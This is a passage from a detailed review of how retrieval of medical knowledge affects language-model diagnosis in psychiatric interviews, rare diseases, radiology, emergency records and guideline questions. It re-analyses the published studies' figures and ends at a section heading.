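| Missing checks | Criteria and exclusions still unanswered | Seven, including past mania, psychosis, frequency of anxiety and risk of self-harm |
| Live alternatives | Diagnoses still possible | Depression, anxiety, mixed, other |
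| Supports | Retrieved advice on what to check | Screen for mania and psychosis first |
| Reliability | Scores and warnings for the supports | 4 out of 5, no contradictions |

To fill these fields, the model first summarises the known facts and marks the rest as "not mentioned" or "unclear". This summary provides the first three fields and is also the search query. The search provides the supports and their reliability scores.

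Each entry in the knowledge store, called the Psychiatric Reasoning Bank, describes a moment in a consultation rather than a disease or a complete case. It records what the patient had said by then, which criterion or exclusion was still open, and why a particular question would help. A language model wrote the entries from clinical references and simulated consultations based on training records.

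The entries leave out the diagnosis, so the model can't copy one from them, as it could from the past cases in MoodAngels. Li and colleagues checked 100 entries and found no diagnoses. They also found no copies of test profiles or test dialogues in the bank.

A reliability gate is meant to keep poor entries from reaching the interviewing model. A language model scores each entry from 1 to 5, and the system rescales the score to run from 0 to 1 and blocks entries below 0.2. Since a score of 2 becomes (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, only entries scored 1 fail. These make up about 2% of the bank, so the gate should block very little, unless the system also recalculates reliability for each new query, as its pseudocode suggests.

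In the published interview, the system asks in the third turn whether the student has had days of little sleep and unusual energy, or has heard voices, and the student says no. It then asks how the anxiety compares with the low mood. The student answers that anxiety comes about five times a week but the low mood is worse. The number of open checks falls from seven to none over nine turns, and the system correctly diagnoses depression. However, the record of the system's state shows one doubtful step. The system drops "other" because the symptoms had lasted more than two weeks, even though "other" includes insomnia, which can last for months.

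If the system writes a repetitive or uninformative question, it tries once more. If that also fails, it can take a question from the closest reliable entry in the bank.

### How Li and colleagues trained and tested it

The data are 1,600 real Chinese psychiatric records from 2019 to 2023, with names and other identifying details removed. Li and colleagues used 1,200 for training and building the bank, and kept 400 for testing. They produced 602 test interviews from those 400, each lasting up to ten turns and ending in one of four categories: depression, anxiety, mixed anxiety and depression, or other.

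The patient simulator had two versions, and the second was harder for every system. It could answer fewer questions from the profile (89% vs. 93%) and more often mentioned symptoms that the profile didn't support (5% vs. 3%).

The main version of the system uses Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained first to imitate example turns, and then with simulated patients through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. Most of the reward depended on reaching the right diagnosis, with smaller rewards for questions that resolved a missing check and for reasoning that a judging model approved.

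The 165 interviews labelled "other" involve sleep problems, reactions to stress, substance use, personality features, and unspecified or milder conditions. None involves a bipolar or psychotic disorder. The system prioritizes questions about mania and psychosis, but in this test the answers would almost never point to the correct category, and each question uses one of ten turns. The test therefore can't show the benefit of a mania check like the one in the woman's case.

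### Where the accuracy came from

Li and colleagues trained several versions of the same model, varying what it reads and how they reward it. Comparing these versions and two simpler baselines shows roughly what each addition contributes.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, standard simulator | Accuracy, second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 43.0% | 33.4% |
| Trained on example turns | 53.4% | 44.0% |
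| Reinforcement learning, reading only the conversation | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| The same, with retrieved notes added (standard RAG) | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Notes arranged under the five headings | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| Five-field state also used for rewards | 68.2% | 59.0% |
| Full system, with retries and fallback questions | 69.0% | 59.8% |

Training accounts for about 20 of the 26 points between the first row and the last. Adding retrieval from the bank to the version that reads only the conversation gains 2.6 points with either simulator, as the next row shows. That may understate the value of the bank's contents, because the process that built the bank also produced the example turns used in training, so even the model that never searched had learned from much of the same material.

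Letting the interviewing model and the rewards use the same state added 1.5 points over arranging the notes under headings, or about nine of the 602 interviews. That is less than retrieval added, so Li and colleagues' own figures don't really support their conclusion that most of the improvement comes from sharing the state.

They also report no margin of error for that step. Their intervals compare the full system with each simpler version and come from resampling the test cases, so they leave out the variation from retraining the same design. Some are also surprisingly narrow. The 95% interval for the last 0.8 points runs from 0.1 to 1.7, which would mean that one version was right and the other wrong in only about six interviews, even though both choose their wording partly at random.

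Other experiments changed one part of the full system or matched the amount of text in the prompt. All these figures are for the standard simulator.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 69.0% |
| No reliability gate | 66.5% |
| Standard RAG with prompts matched in length to the full system's | 66.2% |
| No bank | 65.7% |
| Reliability scores shuffled among entries | 65.7% |
| Random entries from the bank | 64.1% |
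| No written reasoning before each action | 61.5% |

Matching the prompt length barely changed the result for standard RAG (66.2% against 66.0%), so longer prompts don't explain the full system's advantage. Random entries did worse than no bank, which suggests that the entries' relevance matters. Random records did help in the Singapore pain study, but they included diagnoses, which the bank's entries don't. An irrelevant entry therefore adds little useful information and may lead to a pointless question.

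The reliability results are harder to interpret. Removing the gate lowered performance by 2.5 points, which is a lot if the gate blocks only 2% of entries. The model also takes the reliability scores as input, so losing that information may explain part of the drop. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

Removing the written reasoning reduced performance more than twice as much as removing the bank did. This fits the idea that models have often learned the relevant facts but fail to apply them. The evidence is only indirect, because the model was trained to reason in writing and may do unusually badly when it can't.

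### Would a checklist do as well?

Li and colleagues also tested a version of their model that tracked a fixed set of topics, much like a checklist: symptoms, duration, effect on daily life, safety, signs of psychosis or mania, stress and substance use. It scored 66.5% with the standard simulator, slightly above the 66.0% for standard RAG. They don't make clear whether the checklist version also searched the bank, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Xu and colleagues' benchmark uses a related idea, an interview whose phases follow a fixed order.

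Results from hiding one field of the state at a time support the same conclusion. Averaged over the two simulators, the full system scored 64.4%. Hiding the missing checks lowered this to 60.1%, the largest drop, while hiding the retrieved supports lowered it to 61.2%. The share of questions that filled a gap in the evidence fell from 54% to 41% without the missing checks and to 48% without the supports. The model could write the list of missing checks, its most useful guide to what to ask, without searching, because the list comes from its own summary of the conversation.

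These drops probably exaggerate the importance of each field, because the model was trained with all five and an empty one would differ from its training data. The summaries are also imperfect. Two medically trained annotators examined 100 turns and judged 76% of the missing-check lists fully correct.

### Retrieval without the training

Li and colleagues ran MRD-RAG as a baseline on Qwen3-8B, without their training. It scored 46.0% with the standard simulator and 36.5% with the second, compared with 43.0% and 33.4% for the plain model. It trailed the full system by 23 points, but most of that difference comes from training, so it is weak evidence of how the two retrieval methods compare.

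The gain of about 3 points is similar to the gains in two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Baichuan-M2, whose accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.7 points when the bank was added without further training. All these results come from the same 400 test records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be across separate groups of patients.

MRD-RAG's gain varied by diagnosis. With the standard simulator, the F1 score rose from 40 to 51 for anxiety and from 31 to 40 for mixed cases, but hardly changed for "other" and fell slightly for depression. With the second simulator, the score for "other" fell from 33 to 21. One possible reason is that "other" isn't a disease and has no description to retrieve, so a system that compares the patient with known diseases may pick one of those instead.

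Human ratings are the clearest evidence that retrieval changes the questions. A psychiatrist and two medically trained graduate students rated the next question each system proposed after 80 partial dialogues, without knowing which system had written it. On a five-point scale for checking safety risks and exclusions, plain Qwen3-8B averaged 2.85 and MRD-RAG averaged 3.45. Ratings for how much the answer would narrow the diagnosis rose from 3.05 to 3.58, while ratings for natural wording barely changed.

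Better questions may not explain the better diagnoses, though. The partial dialogues come from MDD-5k, a public collection of psychiatric conversations written by language models. When Li and colleagues gave the systems complete dialogues from the same collection and asked only for a diagnosis, MRD-RAG scored 38.6% and the plain model 34.8%. This 3.8-point gain can't come from questioning, because the conversations were already finished, yet it is at least as large as the gain in live interviews. The two tests used different patients, so the comparison is loose, but retrieval may have mainly helped the model interpret the answers it already had.

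## When retrieved knowledge improves a diagnosis and when it harms it

A small average gain, such as the 3 points that MRD-RAG added to Qwen3-8B in the psychiatric interviews, can be the net result of large effects in both directions, because retrieval may correct the diagnosis for some patients and make it wrong for others. The net effect depends on how often the search finds the patient's disease, how much the score rises when it does, and how much it falls when it doesn't.

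### The break-even hit rate

Divide the patients into hits, whose true disease is among the retrieved entries, and misses, whose disease isn't. If h is the share of hits, overall accuracy is h times the accuracy among hits plus (1 − h) times the accuracy among misses. This holds both with and without retrieval, so subtracting one from the other gives

gain = h × G − (1 − h) × L.

G is the accuracy with retrieval minus the accuracy without it, among the hits. L is the accuracy without retrieval minus the accuracy with it, among the misses. When both are positive, retrieval helps only if

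h > L / (G + L).

If wrong entries do no damage, L is zero and retrieval pays at any hit rate.

In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models symptom descriptions of the 121 diseases in the first edition of China's national rare disease catalogue, with the names and genetic details removed. Each model had to name one main diagnosis and five alternatives, and its answer counted as correct if the disease was among the six. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 58 of the 121 right in English, and 96 when it could also read the single closest entry in a knowledge store.

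Zhong and colleagues count 104 "correct retrievals", which are cases in which the model's main diagnosis matched the one in the retrieved entry, even if the entry was wrong. The count therefore doesn't measure how often retrieval found the right disease. It can still serve as an illustration if we assume that all 96 correct diagnoses fall within the 104, and that before retrieval the model was equally accurate on those 104 cases and on the rest. The first assumption roughly fits the observation that the model consistently failed when the entry was wrong.

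| | 104 hits | 17 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with retrieval | 92.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy without retrieval (assumed equal) | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Change | +44.4 points | −47.9 points |

The hits add 38 points and the misses take away 7, for the observed gain of 31. The break-even hit rate is about 52%, or 47.9 / (44.4 + 47.9). Below that, the model would have done better without the store.

The break-even figure is less certain than the gain. It rises only to 54% if the hits are instead the 109 cases in which the stored entry named the right disease somewhere. But an easy case is probably easy for both the search and the model, so the model may already have been more accurate among the hits. If Qwen2.5-7B had originally got 55 of the 104 hits right and only 3 of the 17 misses, the overall gain would still be 31 points, but the model would have had few correct answers to lose among the misses,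 and break-even would fall to 31%. Zhong and colleagues don't report the original accuracy for each group, so the true figure could be well below 52%.

### What the small model borrowed

The store in this experiment contained GPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions. GPT-4o answered 109 correctly, and Zhong and colleagues deliberately kept its mistakes to test whether the small model would follow them. It did. For each description, the search could find an entry written in response to almost exactly the same text, so most of the rise from 58 to 96 measures how well a weak model can pass on a stronger model's answers. A hospital that filled its store with encyclopedia pages shouldn't expect the same improvement.

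Retrieving a correct entry didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Qwen2.5-7B identified glycogen storage disease without retrieval but got the case wrong after retrieval, even though the store's main diagnosis was right. When given an entry, the model also often stopped listing alternative diagnoses, which gave it fewer chances to be right.

The same store could well have made a better model less accurate. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger version, got 101 of the 121 right without retrieval. If it had copied the entries as closely as the small version did, it would have got 96 right, and its break-even hit rate would have been 90%. Zhong and colleagues tested retrieval only on the weakest model, and a larger one might have ignored some of the wrong entries. But a model that is usually right has less to gain from a hit and more to lose from a miss, so it needs either a more accurate search or a better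 ability to ignore wrong entries.

### Stronger models usually gain less

In *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in rheumatology. They tested five models on ten cases from a German specialist centre, with and without passages from rheumatology guidelines, and concluded that the smaller models benefited most consistently. Mixtral-8x7b had the highest F1 score for diagnosis, 72% with retrieval, but Nemotron-70b reached 71% without it, and a one-point difference means very little with ten cases. The main results also list top scores across the test conditions instead of each model's change with retrieval, so they only weakly support the claim about small models. All five models are about two years old or older.

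In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 25 models and 104 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered first from its own knowledge, then with the results of a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and then with a report from a multi-step search.

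In the multi-step search, Mistral Large first picks out the key findings in the question. A supervising program then assigns each answer option to a separate research module, which searches Radiopaedia for that option and can rephrase its query if the results are poor. GPT-4o-mini turns what the modules found into a report with evidence for and against every option, and the model under test reads the report before answering.

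Averaging the published counts for each size group gives the following.

| Models | Accuracy without retrieval | Change with one search | Change with multi-step report | Share of errors the report removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small | 52% | +4.4 points | +11.4 points | 24% |
| 7 mid-sized | 71% | +1.4 points | +7.4 points | 25% |
| 6 very large | 80% | 0.0 points | +3.0 points | 16% |

The gain shrinks steadily as models get stronger, partly because stronger models have fewer errors to correct. The report reduced errors by about the same proportion in small and mid-sized models, and by a smaller proportion, on average, in very large ones. Results varied among the very large models. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 76% to 86%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%.

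GPT-5's accuracy seems to have depended a great deal on how it received the information. It scored 82% alone, 80% with a single search and 88% with the multi-step report. With only 104 questions, Wind and colleagues could not rule out chance for any of these differences. If the rise to 88% is real, GPT-5 may have lacked facts that a single search didn't find, or it may have known them and needed the evidence laid out side by side. Wind and colleagues did not test the model with a report it had written from memory, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

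The small models may also have benefited from another model's knowledge, as Qwen2.5-7B did from GPT-4o's. Ministral-8B rose from 47% to 66% using a report written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions were also multiple choice, so the system always researched the correct answer along with the wrong ones, whereas in an open diagnosis the search has to find the right disease first.

### A radiologist with the same report

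Wind and colleagues also gave the questions to a board-certified radiologist with seven years of experience. The radiologist answered 51% correctly from memory and 68% correctly with the multi-step reports but without any model's answer. This 17-point gain is larger than that of nearly every model, including most of the small ones.

The experiment shows that the reports contained useful information, since the radiologist could draw on them without a language model's help. But the 17-point gain may overstate how much the reports helped, because the radiologist answered the same questions twice, first unaided and then with the reports, and also rated the retrieved text for relevance. On a second set of 65 board-exam questions, the radiologist's score rose from 74% to 85%, a change that could be due to chance.

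People probably have more to gain than strong models, at least when it comes to facts. Seventeen of the 25 models significantly outperformed the radiologist when both worked from memory, but only three did when both had the report. Zhong and colleagues found similarly large gaps when they asked 11 physicians how many of the 121 catalogued diseases they could diagnose, with answers ranging from 1 to 98.

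### Ordinary emergency patients

The cases so far were exam questions, disease descriptions or a handful of selected patients. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone with the same model plus a search of 30 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research. Each version received the patient's history and personal details in one run, and in a second run also received the first vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure.

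| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis right, history only | 82.0% | 80.9% |
| At least one diagnosis right, with vital signs | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| Share of diagnoses matched, history only | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Share of diagnoses matched, with vital signs | 70.3% | 69.8% |

With retrieval, the model did 0.4 to 1.2 points worse on all four measures. Gaber and colleagues give no margin of error for these differences, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged which diagnoses matched, so the results don't establish that retrieval did harm, but they make a benefit of several points unlikely for this model and retrieval store.

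Gaber and colleagues view retrieval more favourably. They note that the version with retrieval improved more when given vital signs, and suggest that the abstracts helped it interpret them. That may be true, but this version started from a lower baseline and never outperformed the plain model.

A plausible reason for the lack of benefit is that research abstracts rarely contain the information the model lacked. The reference diagnoses came from hospital discharge, after tests and sometimes days of observation. If two causes of abdominal pain look the same on arrival, an abstract about either one won't show which one the patient has.

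Retrieval had a clearer effect on triage, the rating of how urgently a patient needs care. With the history alone, it raised the share of exactly correct ratings from 62.2% to 64.1%, but it lowered a more lenient score, which also accepts most ratings that are one level too urgent, from 82.8% to 78.2%. With retrieval, more of the errors were ratings that were not urgent enough or were at least two levels too urgent, so an emergency department might reasonably prefer the version without it.

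### Rare diseases have more room for improvement

The break-even formula suggests that retrieval should help more with rare diseases. If a model is right only 20% of the time without help, a wrong entry can do little harm. If that model copied entries as Qwen2.5-7B did, retrieval would break even at a hit rate of about 22%.

The largest reported gains come from rare diseases. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which searches the medical literature, the web and a bank of past cases, and uses specialised tools to analyse symptoms and genes. It then proposes diagnoses, looks for more evidence for or against each one, and starts again if the evidence supports none of them. *Nature* published the final version in February 2026, but the figures below are from the first version.

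Averaged over five public datasets, GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 26% of cases on its own and in 55% as the core of DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 26% to 57%. Both models are now old, but these gains of about 30 percentage points are far larger than any in the emergency or radiology tests.

It isn't clear how much of DeepRare's performance comes from retrieval. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested three of its parts separately with GPT-4o. For one set of 40 cases, they report "improvements" of 40% from similar cases, 62% from web knowledge, 64% from the self-checking step and 70% from the whole system. But they also give 70% as one of the whole system's two scores on this set, so these numbers may be accuracies rather than gains. Either way, the parts' contributions overlap heavily, because web knowledge and self-checking each achieve most of the full result alone. Self-checking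 also involves new searches, so testing it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of retrieval.

Removing one component at a time from an earlier system, *RareAgents* (2024), had smaller effects. With Llama-3.1-8B as its model, the full system ranked the right disease first in about 45% of cases. Accuracy fell to 40% without its long-term memory, and to 44% without its medical tools or without the discussion among simulated specialists.

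New information about the patient can matter as much as medical knowledge. Adding genetic sequencing data, which a search for disease descriptions could not have supplied, raised DeepRare's accuracy from 47% to 71% for 109 patients at a Shanghai hospital.

DeepRare also did relatively well on hospital records. It ranked the right disease first in 29% of 1,875 rare-disease cases from MIMIC-IV, the database used in the emergency test, compared with 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and 20% for a DeepSeek model with web search. These systems differ in their underlying models as well as in what they can look up, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what retrieval adds.

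Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined 15 studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Systems with retrieval, agents or additional training ranked the right disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. Most of the studies contributed only one kind of system, so these averages compare different models on different patients. Four papers compared a plain model with an augmented one on the same benchmark, and the augmented version scored higher each time, by 4.5 to 36 points.

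Nguyen and colleagues rated all the results at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases might have been in the models' training data. Web search could also leak the answers, because many rare-disease test cases come from published articles, and a system that searches the literature could find the article a case came from, which names the patient's disease.

The strongest hint that retrieval helps with missing knowledge comes from one study in their review. MINT, a model with additional training on rare diseases, was right 47.6% of the time for diseases in its training set but only 7.0% for others. A baseline with retrieval reached 13.8% on those other diseases, which is still poor but roughly twice MINT's accuracy. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) combines the two approaches by giving a model both specialised training and a graph that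 links genetic variants, symptoms and diseases.

### Rare diseases are also harder to find

A search misses more often among thousands of rare diseases than among a few common ones. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* (Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan, 2026) measured this with 10,895 test cases and 1,727 diseases. The study kept all cases from the same article in the same part of the data so that a test case could not have a near-copy in the training set.

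The full system combines keyword search, embedding search and a simple trained classifier, then reorders the results. It placed the true disease in its top ten for 55% of cases, while the classifier alone, which relies on how often each word occurs, did so for 63%.

The classifier had learned from other patients with the same diseases, while the two searches compared each case with a general profile of the disease. That may explain why the classifier did better, and it suggests past cases could be particularly useful for finding rare diseases. But this works only for diseases with enough published cases to learn from.

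For rare diseases, then, a model has more to gain from each hit but will get fewer hits. The net effect probably varies by disease. Nguyen and colleagues found that models working alone did best on a benchmark where 2% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and much worse on one where 53% do. But they compared accuracy, not the gain from retrieval, so we can't tell from their figures whether the rarest diseases benefit most.

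### What a wrong or irrelevant passage does

In the radiology test, the radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions, and a single incorrect or off-topic statement was enough to fail a text. On those 48 questions, the multi-step report raised average accuracy from 68% to 81%. Judging from the published averages, accuracy also rose by about 3 points on the other 56, so the imperfect text did no harm overall. Some of it presumably still contained useful facts.

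The average doesn't show that a fair number of answers were right without the report and wrong with it. Wind and colleagues list how many wrong answers each model corrected with the report. Subtracting the model's net improvement from that count gives the number of right answers that became wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 27 | 7 | +20 |
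| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 22 | 17 | +5 |
| Llama3.3-8B | 13 | 10 | +3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 0 | +7 |

Across all 25 models, the report corrected about 15 wrong answers and made about 7 right answers wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. GPT-4-turbo had a net change of only one question, even though 15 of its answers changed between right and wrong.

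The smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, most often changed a correct answer to a wrong one when given retrieved text. It was also wrong on 27 of the 48 questions for which the text was relevant, compared with 3 for GPT-5. Very weak models may need the information most but be unable to use it. GPT-5 changed no correct answers to wrong ones, and it answered 47 of the 56 questions with imperfect text correctly, which suggests it could largely ignore unhelpful text.

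*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that retrieval could be less effective in an earlier generation of models when they had difficulty reconciling the retrieved text with their existing knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, which repeated GPT-4o's mistakes, had a related problem in that it deferred too easily.

An accurate passage can still mislead a diagnosis. A correct description of depression, for example, is hard to ignore when the patient actually has bipolar disorder. Close but wrong matches like this may also explain MRD-RAG's losses on the "other" category in the psychiatric interviews.

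### Why guideline questions are different

Retrieval looks much more reliable when the task is to answer questions about a document. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer. They asked five models to answer them with and without passages from that guideline, keeping everything else the same. Another language model, which wasn't told which answers had used retrieval, graded accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged false or invented statements.

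| Model | Change in accuracy score | Answers with false statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28% → 4% |

The weaker models again gained most in accuracy, and the changes for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance. Both were already close to the top of the scale, so they had little room to improve. But all five models, including these two, made far fewer false statements. A study that measured only accuracy could easily have missed the main benefit for the two strongest models. Both models date from 2025, so these results don't show how much retrieval would help the frontier models of late 2026.

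Three surgeons also rated the answers, and their scores agreed with the automated ones. They were not told which answers had used retrieval, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time, even though Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations. Their expectations could therefore have influenced their ratings. The clues that revealed which answers used retrieval may also have affected the automated judge's scores. The judge did not simply score longer answers higher, though, because retrieval cut the average length from 484 words to 264.

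These results don't carry over to diagnosis, because the correct answers came from the same guideline that the models could search. The search included the relevant passage in its five results 92% of the time, and a model that found the passage mainly had to restate it. Only five of the 50 questions described a patient. When Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct section, it scored 4.96 out of 5 and made no false statements, but a diagnostic manual has no section that contains the answer for a particular patient.

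## One retrieval method tested on synthetic and real psychiatric records

In a psychiatric interview, a retrieved guideline has to help the model ask useful questions or better understand the patient's replies. LingxiDiagBench, the Chinese benchmark mentioned in earlier sections, tests one retrieval method on simulated patients, some with synthetic records and some with real ones. Xu and colleagues found that retrieval gave the best score on the synthetic patients but not on the real-record patients, and suggested that its benefit "may be data-dependent". However, their tables show that most of this contrast comes from models that were never tested with retrieval on real-record patients.

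### The patients and the interviews

The 1,709 real cases come from recordings of about 4,500 outpatients at the Shanghai Mental Health Center in 2023 and 2024. Xu and colleagues put the features of these cases into a graph and sampled from it to write the 16,000 synthetic records, so the two collections have nearly the same mix of diagnoses. Depressive episodes make up about 35% of each, anxiety disorders 22% and bipolar disorder 9%.

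The doctor model can interview a patient in four ways. In the free-form interview, it acts as a senior psychiatrist, chooses its own questions and decides when to stop. In the symptom-tree interview, it follows a decision tree that leads from one symptom to the next. Xu and colleagues adapted the trees from MDD-5k, the collection of artificial psychiatric conversations. They note that a tree needs more questions as the number of possible disorders grows.

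The phased interview, called APA-Guided after the American Psychiatric Association, has five stages: three to five screening questions, five to eight about the main symptoms, three to six about specific symptoms and their causes, two to four about suicide and self-harm, and one or two to confirm the information gathered. A full interview takes 14 to 25 questions. Each stage has some compulsory topics, some optional ones and a condition for moving on. Past mania is not compulsory, so the model has to come up with it unprompted or find it in a guideline.

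The fourth strategy adds MRD-RAG to the phased interview. The model reads the diagnostic guidelines for the three most likely disorders while it plans its next question.

After the interview, the same model reads the transcript and makes three separate diagnoses. In the two-class task, which includes only patients who have either depression or anxiety but not both, the model decides which one the patient has. The four-class task adds "both" and "something else". The 12-class task uses categories from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and allows one or two answers.

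The published prompts for this final step contain the conversation and short descriptions of the categories, but no retrieved guidelines. Retrieval can therefore affect the score only by changing the interview. In the original MRD-RAG, the retrieved text also informs the diagnosis. Li and colleagues' results weakly suggest that MRD-RAG mainly helps a model interpret answers it already has. If so, leaving the retrieved text out of the final step would miss most of the benefit.

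### The reported contrast

Xu and colleagues ran 13 models on the synthetic patients and 7 on the real-record patients. They summarised each run with Clf-Ovl, a composite of its results on the three tasks. The table gives the best Clf-Ovl score for each strategy.

| Interview | Best on synthetic patients | Best on real-record patients |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 40.1 (Grok-4.1-Fast) | 49.0 (Qwen3-8B) |
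| Symptom tree | 38.0 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 50.0 (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| Phased | 41.2 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 48.3 (Qwen3-32B) |
| Phased with retrieval | 45.4 (Grok-4.1-Fast) | 47.7 (Qwen3-32B) |

The phased interview with retrieval ranks first by a clear margin on synthetic patients but last on real-record patients, where the symptom tree ranks first. Xu and colleagues note that accuracy is generally higher on the real-record patients, "likely because real clinical cases present more prototypical symptom patterns". If so, guidelines would presumably add little for a patient whose symptoms already look like the textbook description.

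The reported gain from adding retrieval to the phased interview is 5%, but it isn't clear which comparison this refers to. Retrieval raises the best score by 4.2 points, from 41.2 to 45.4, and the average over all 13 models by 2.6 points, from 35.3 to 37.9. The closest match is the 5.3-point difference between the best free-form score and the best score with retrieval, but that difference includes the effect of the phases.

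Comparing the best scores is also risky because they come from different models. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 45.4 on the synthetic patients, but Xu and colleagues report no results for it on real records. GPT-OSS-20B scored 50.0 on the real records but was one of the weaker models on the synthetic patients.

### The same six models on both kinds of patient

Six models (GPT-OSS-20B, Baichuan-M2-32B and four sizes of Qwen3) completed all four kinds of interview with both kinds of patient. Their average composite scores look quite different from the best scores.

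| Interview | Six models, synthetic patients | Six models, real-record patients |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 31.3 | 46.2 |
| Symptom tree | 31.3 | 45.2 |
| Phased | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Phased with retrieval | 34.5 | 45.4 |

On the real-record patients, the symptom tree had the highest single score and the lowest average across the six models. It worked well for GPT-OSS-20B, but Qwen3-8B scored five points lower with it than with the free-form interview, which had the highest average.

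Adding retrieval to the phased interview raised the average by 0.25 points on synthetic patients and lowered it by 0.05 points on real-record patients. This 0.3-point difference is small compared with the spread across individual models, whose changes ranged from −2.7 to +1.8 points. The models that can be compared directly therefore show almost no sign that the benefit of retrieval depends on the kind of patient.

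The benefit of the phased interview, which asks questions in a fixed order, may depend more on the data than the benefit of retrieval does. Compared with the free-form interview, the phased interview added 3.0 points on synthetic patients but lost 0.8 on real-record patients. This may be because Xu and colleagues also used a phased interview to write the synthetic dialogues.

Opposite changes in the three tasks could offset each other in the composite, so the figures below cover each task separately. They are averages for the same six models.

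| Measure | Synthetic: phased → with retrieval | Real-record: phased → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class accuracy | 82.1% → 79.5% | 80.0% → 78.3% |
| Four-class accuracy | 24.9% → 27.3% | 35.9% → 35.6% |
| 12-class top-1 accuracy | 27.8% → 28.4% | 41.8% → 42.7% |

On both synthetic and real-record patients, retrieval slightly lowered accuracy in the two-class task and slightly raised the share of correct first choices in the 12-class task. The two groups differed in direction only in the four-class task, where accuracy rose 2.4 percentage points on synthetic patients and fell 0.3 on real-record patients. The gain amounts to 29 more correct answers out of 1,200, and 25 of those came from three of the six models.

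Retrieval may still have changed the interviews without changing the diagnoses much. Shin and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar accuracy in their simulated psychiatric interviews, but GPT 5.4 took about 15 turns and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 7. They also point out that simulated patients in other benchmarks may reveal more than the doctor model asked for. Asking a good question is less valuable if the patient volunteers the decisive symptom anyway.

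GPT-4o rated the quality of the interviews in LingxiDiagBench on a scale of 1 to 6, and retrieval hardly changed those ratings either. Across the six models, the average fell from 3.24 to 3.13 on synthetic patients and rose from 3.32 to 3.42 on real-record patients. Xu and colleagues report only a moderate correlation (0.43) between interview quality and diagnostic performance, so a better rating would not guarantee a better diagnosis.

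### An unstated formula and one odd score

Xu and colleagues don't give the formula for the composite, but their tables make it possible to work one out. The scores fit

composite = 0.2 × A₂ + 0.3 × A₄ + 0.5 × A₁₂,

where A₂, A₄ and A₁₂ are the averages of the measures reported for the two-, four- and 12-class tasks. Each average includes accuracy and two kinds of F1, and A₁₂ also includes top-1 and top-3 accuracy. For Grok-4.1-Fast with retrieval, the three averages are 86.9, 41.9 and 30.8, which gives 45.4, the published score.

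This formula matches 76 of the 77 published composites to within about 0.1. The exception is Qwen3-4B in the phased interview with synthetic patients, where the published score is 34.2 but the formula gives 31.7. The model's 12-class accuracy was 0.0%, and leaving that zero out of the average gives exactly 34.2. The zero was probably left out, as could happen if a program treated it as missing data.

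The error matters a little because it affects a baseline. With a baseline of 31.7, retrieval helps Qwen3-4B by 1.7 points instead of harming it by 0.8. The average gain for the six models on synthetic patients rises from 0.25 to about 0.7, and the average for all 13 rises from 2.6 to 2.8. The benefit of the phased interview for the six falls from 3.0 to 2.5. These corrections don't restore the reported contrast, but a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence when one misread zero can produce it.

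The composite's weights are also a choice. Half of the score comes from the 12-class task, where three of the five measures are different ways of counting correct answers. The overall score in the benchmark's static tests is a plain average of all 11 measures, so it is not on the same scale as the dynamic composite.

### The five largest gains

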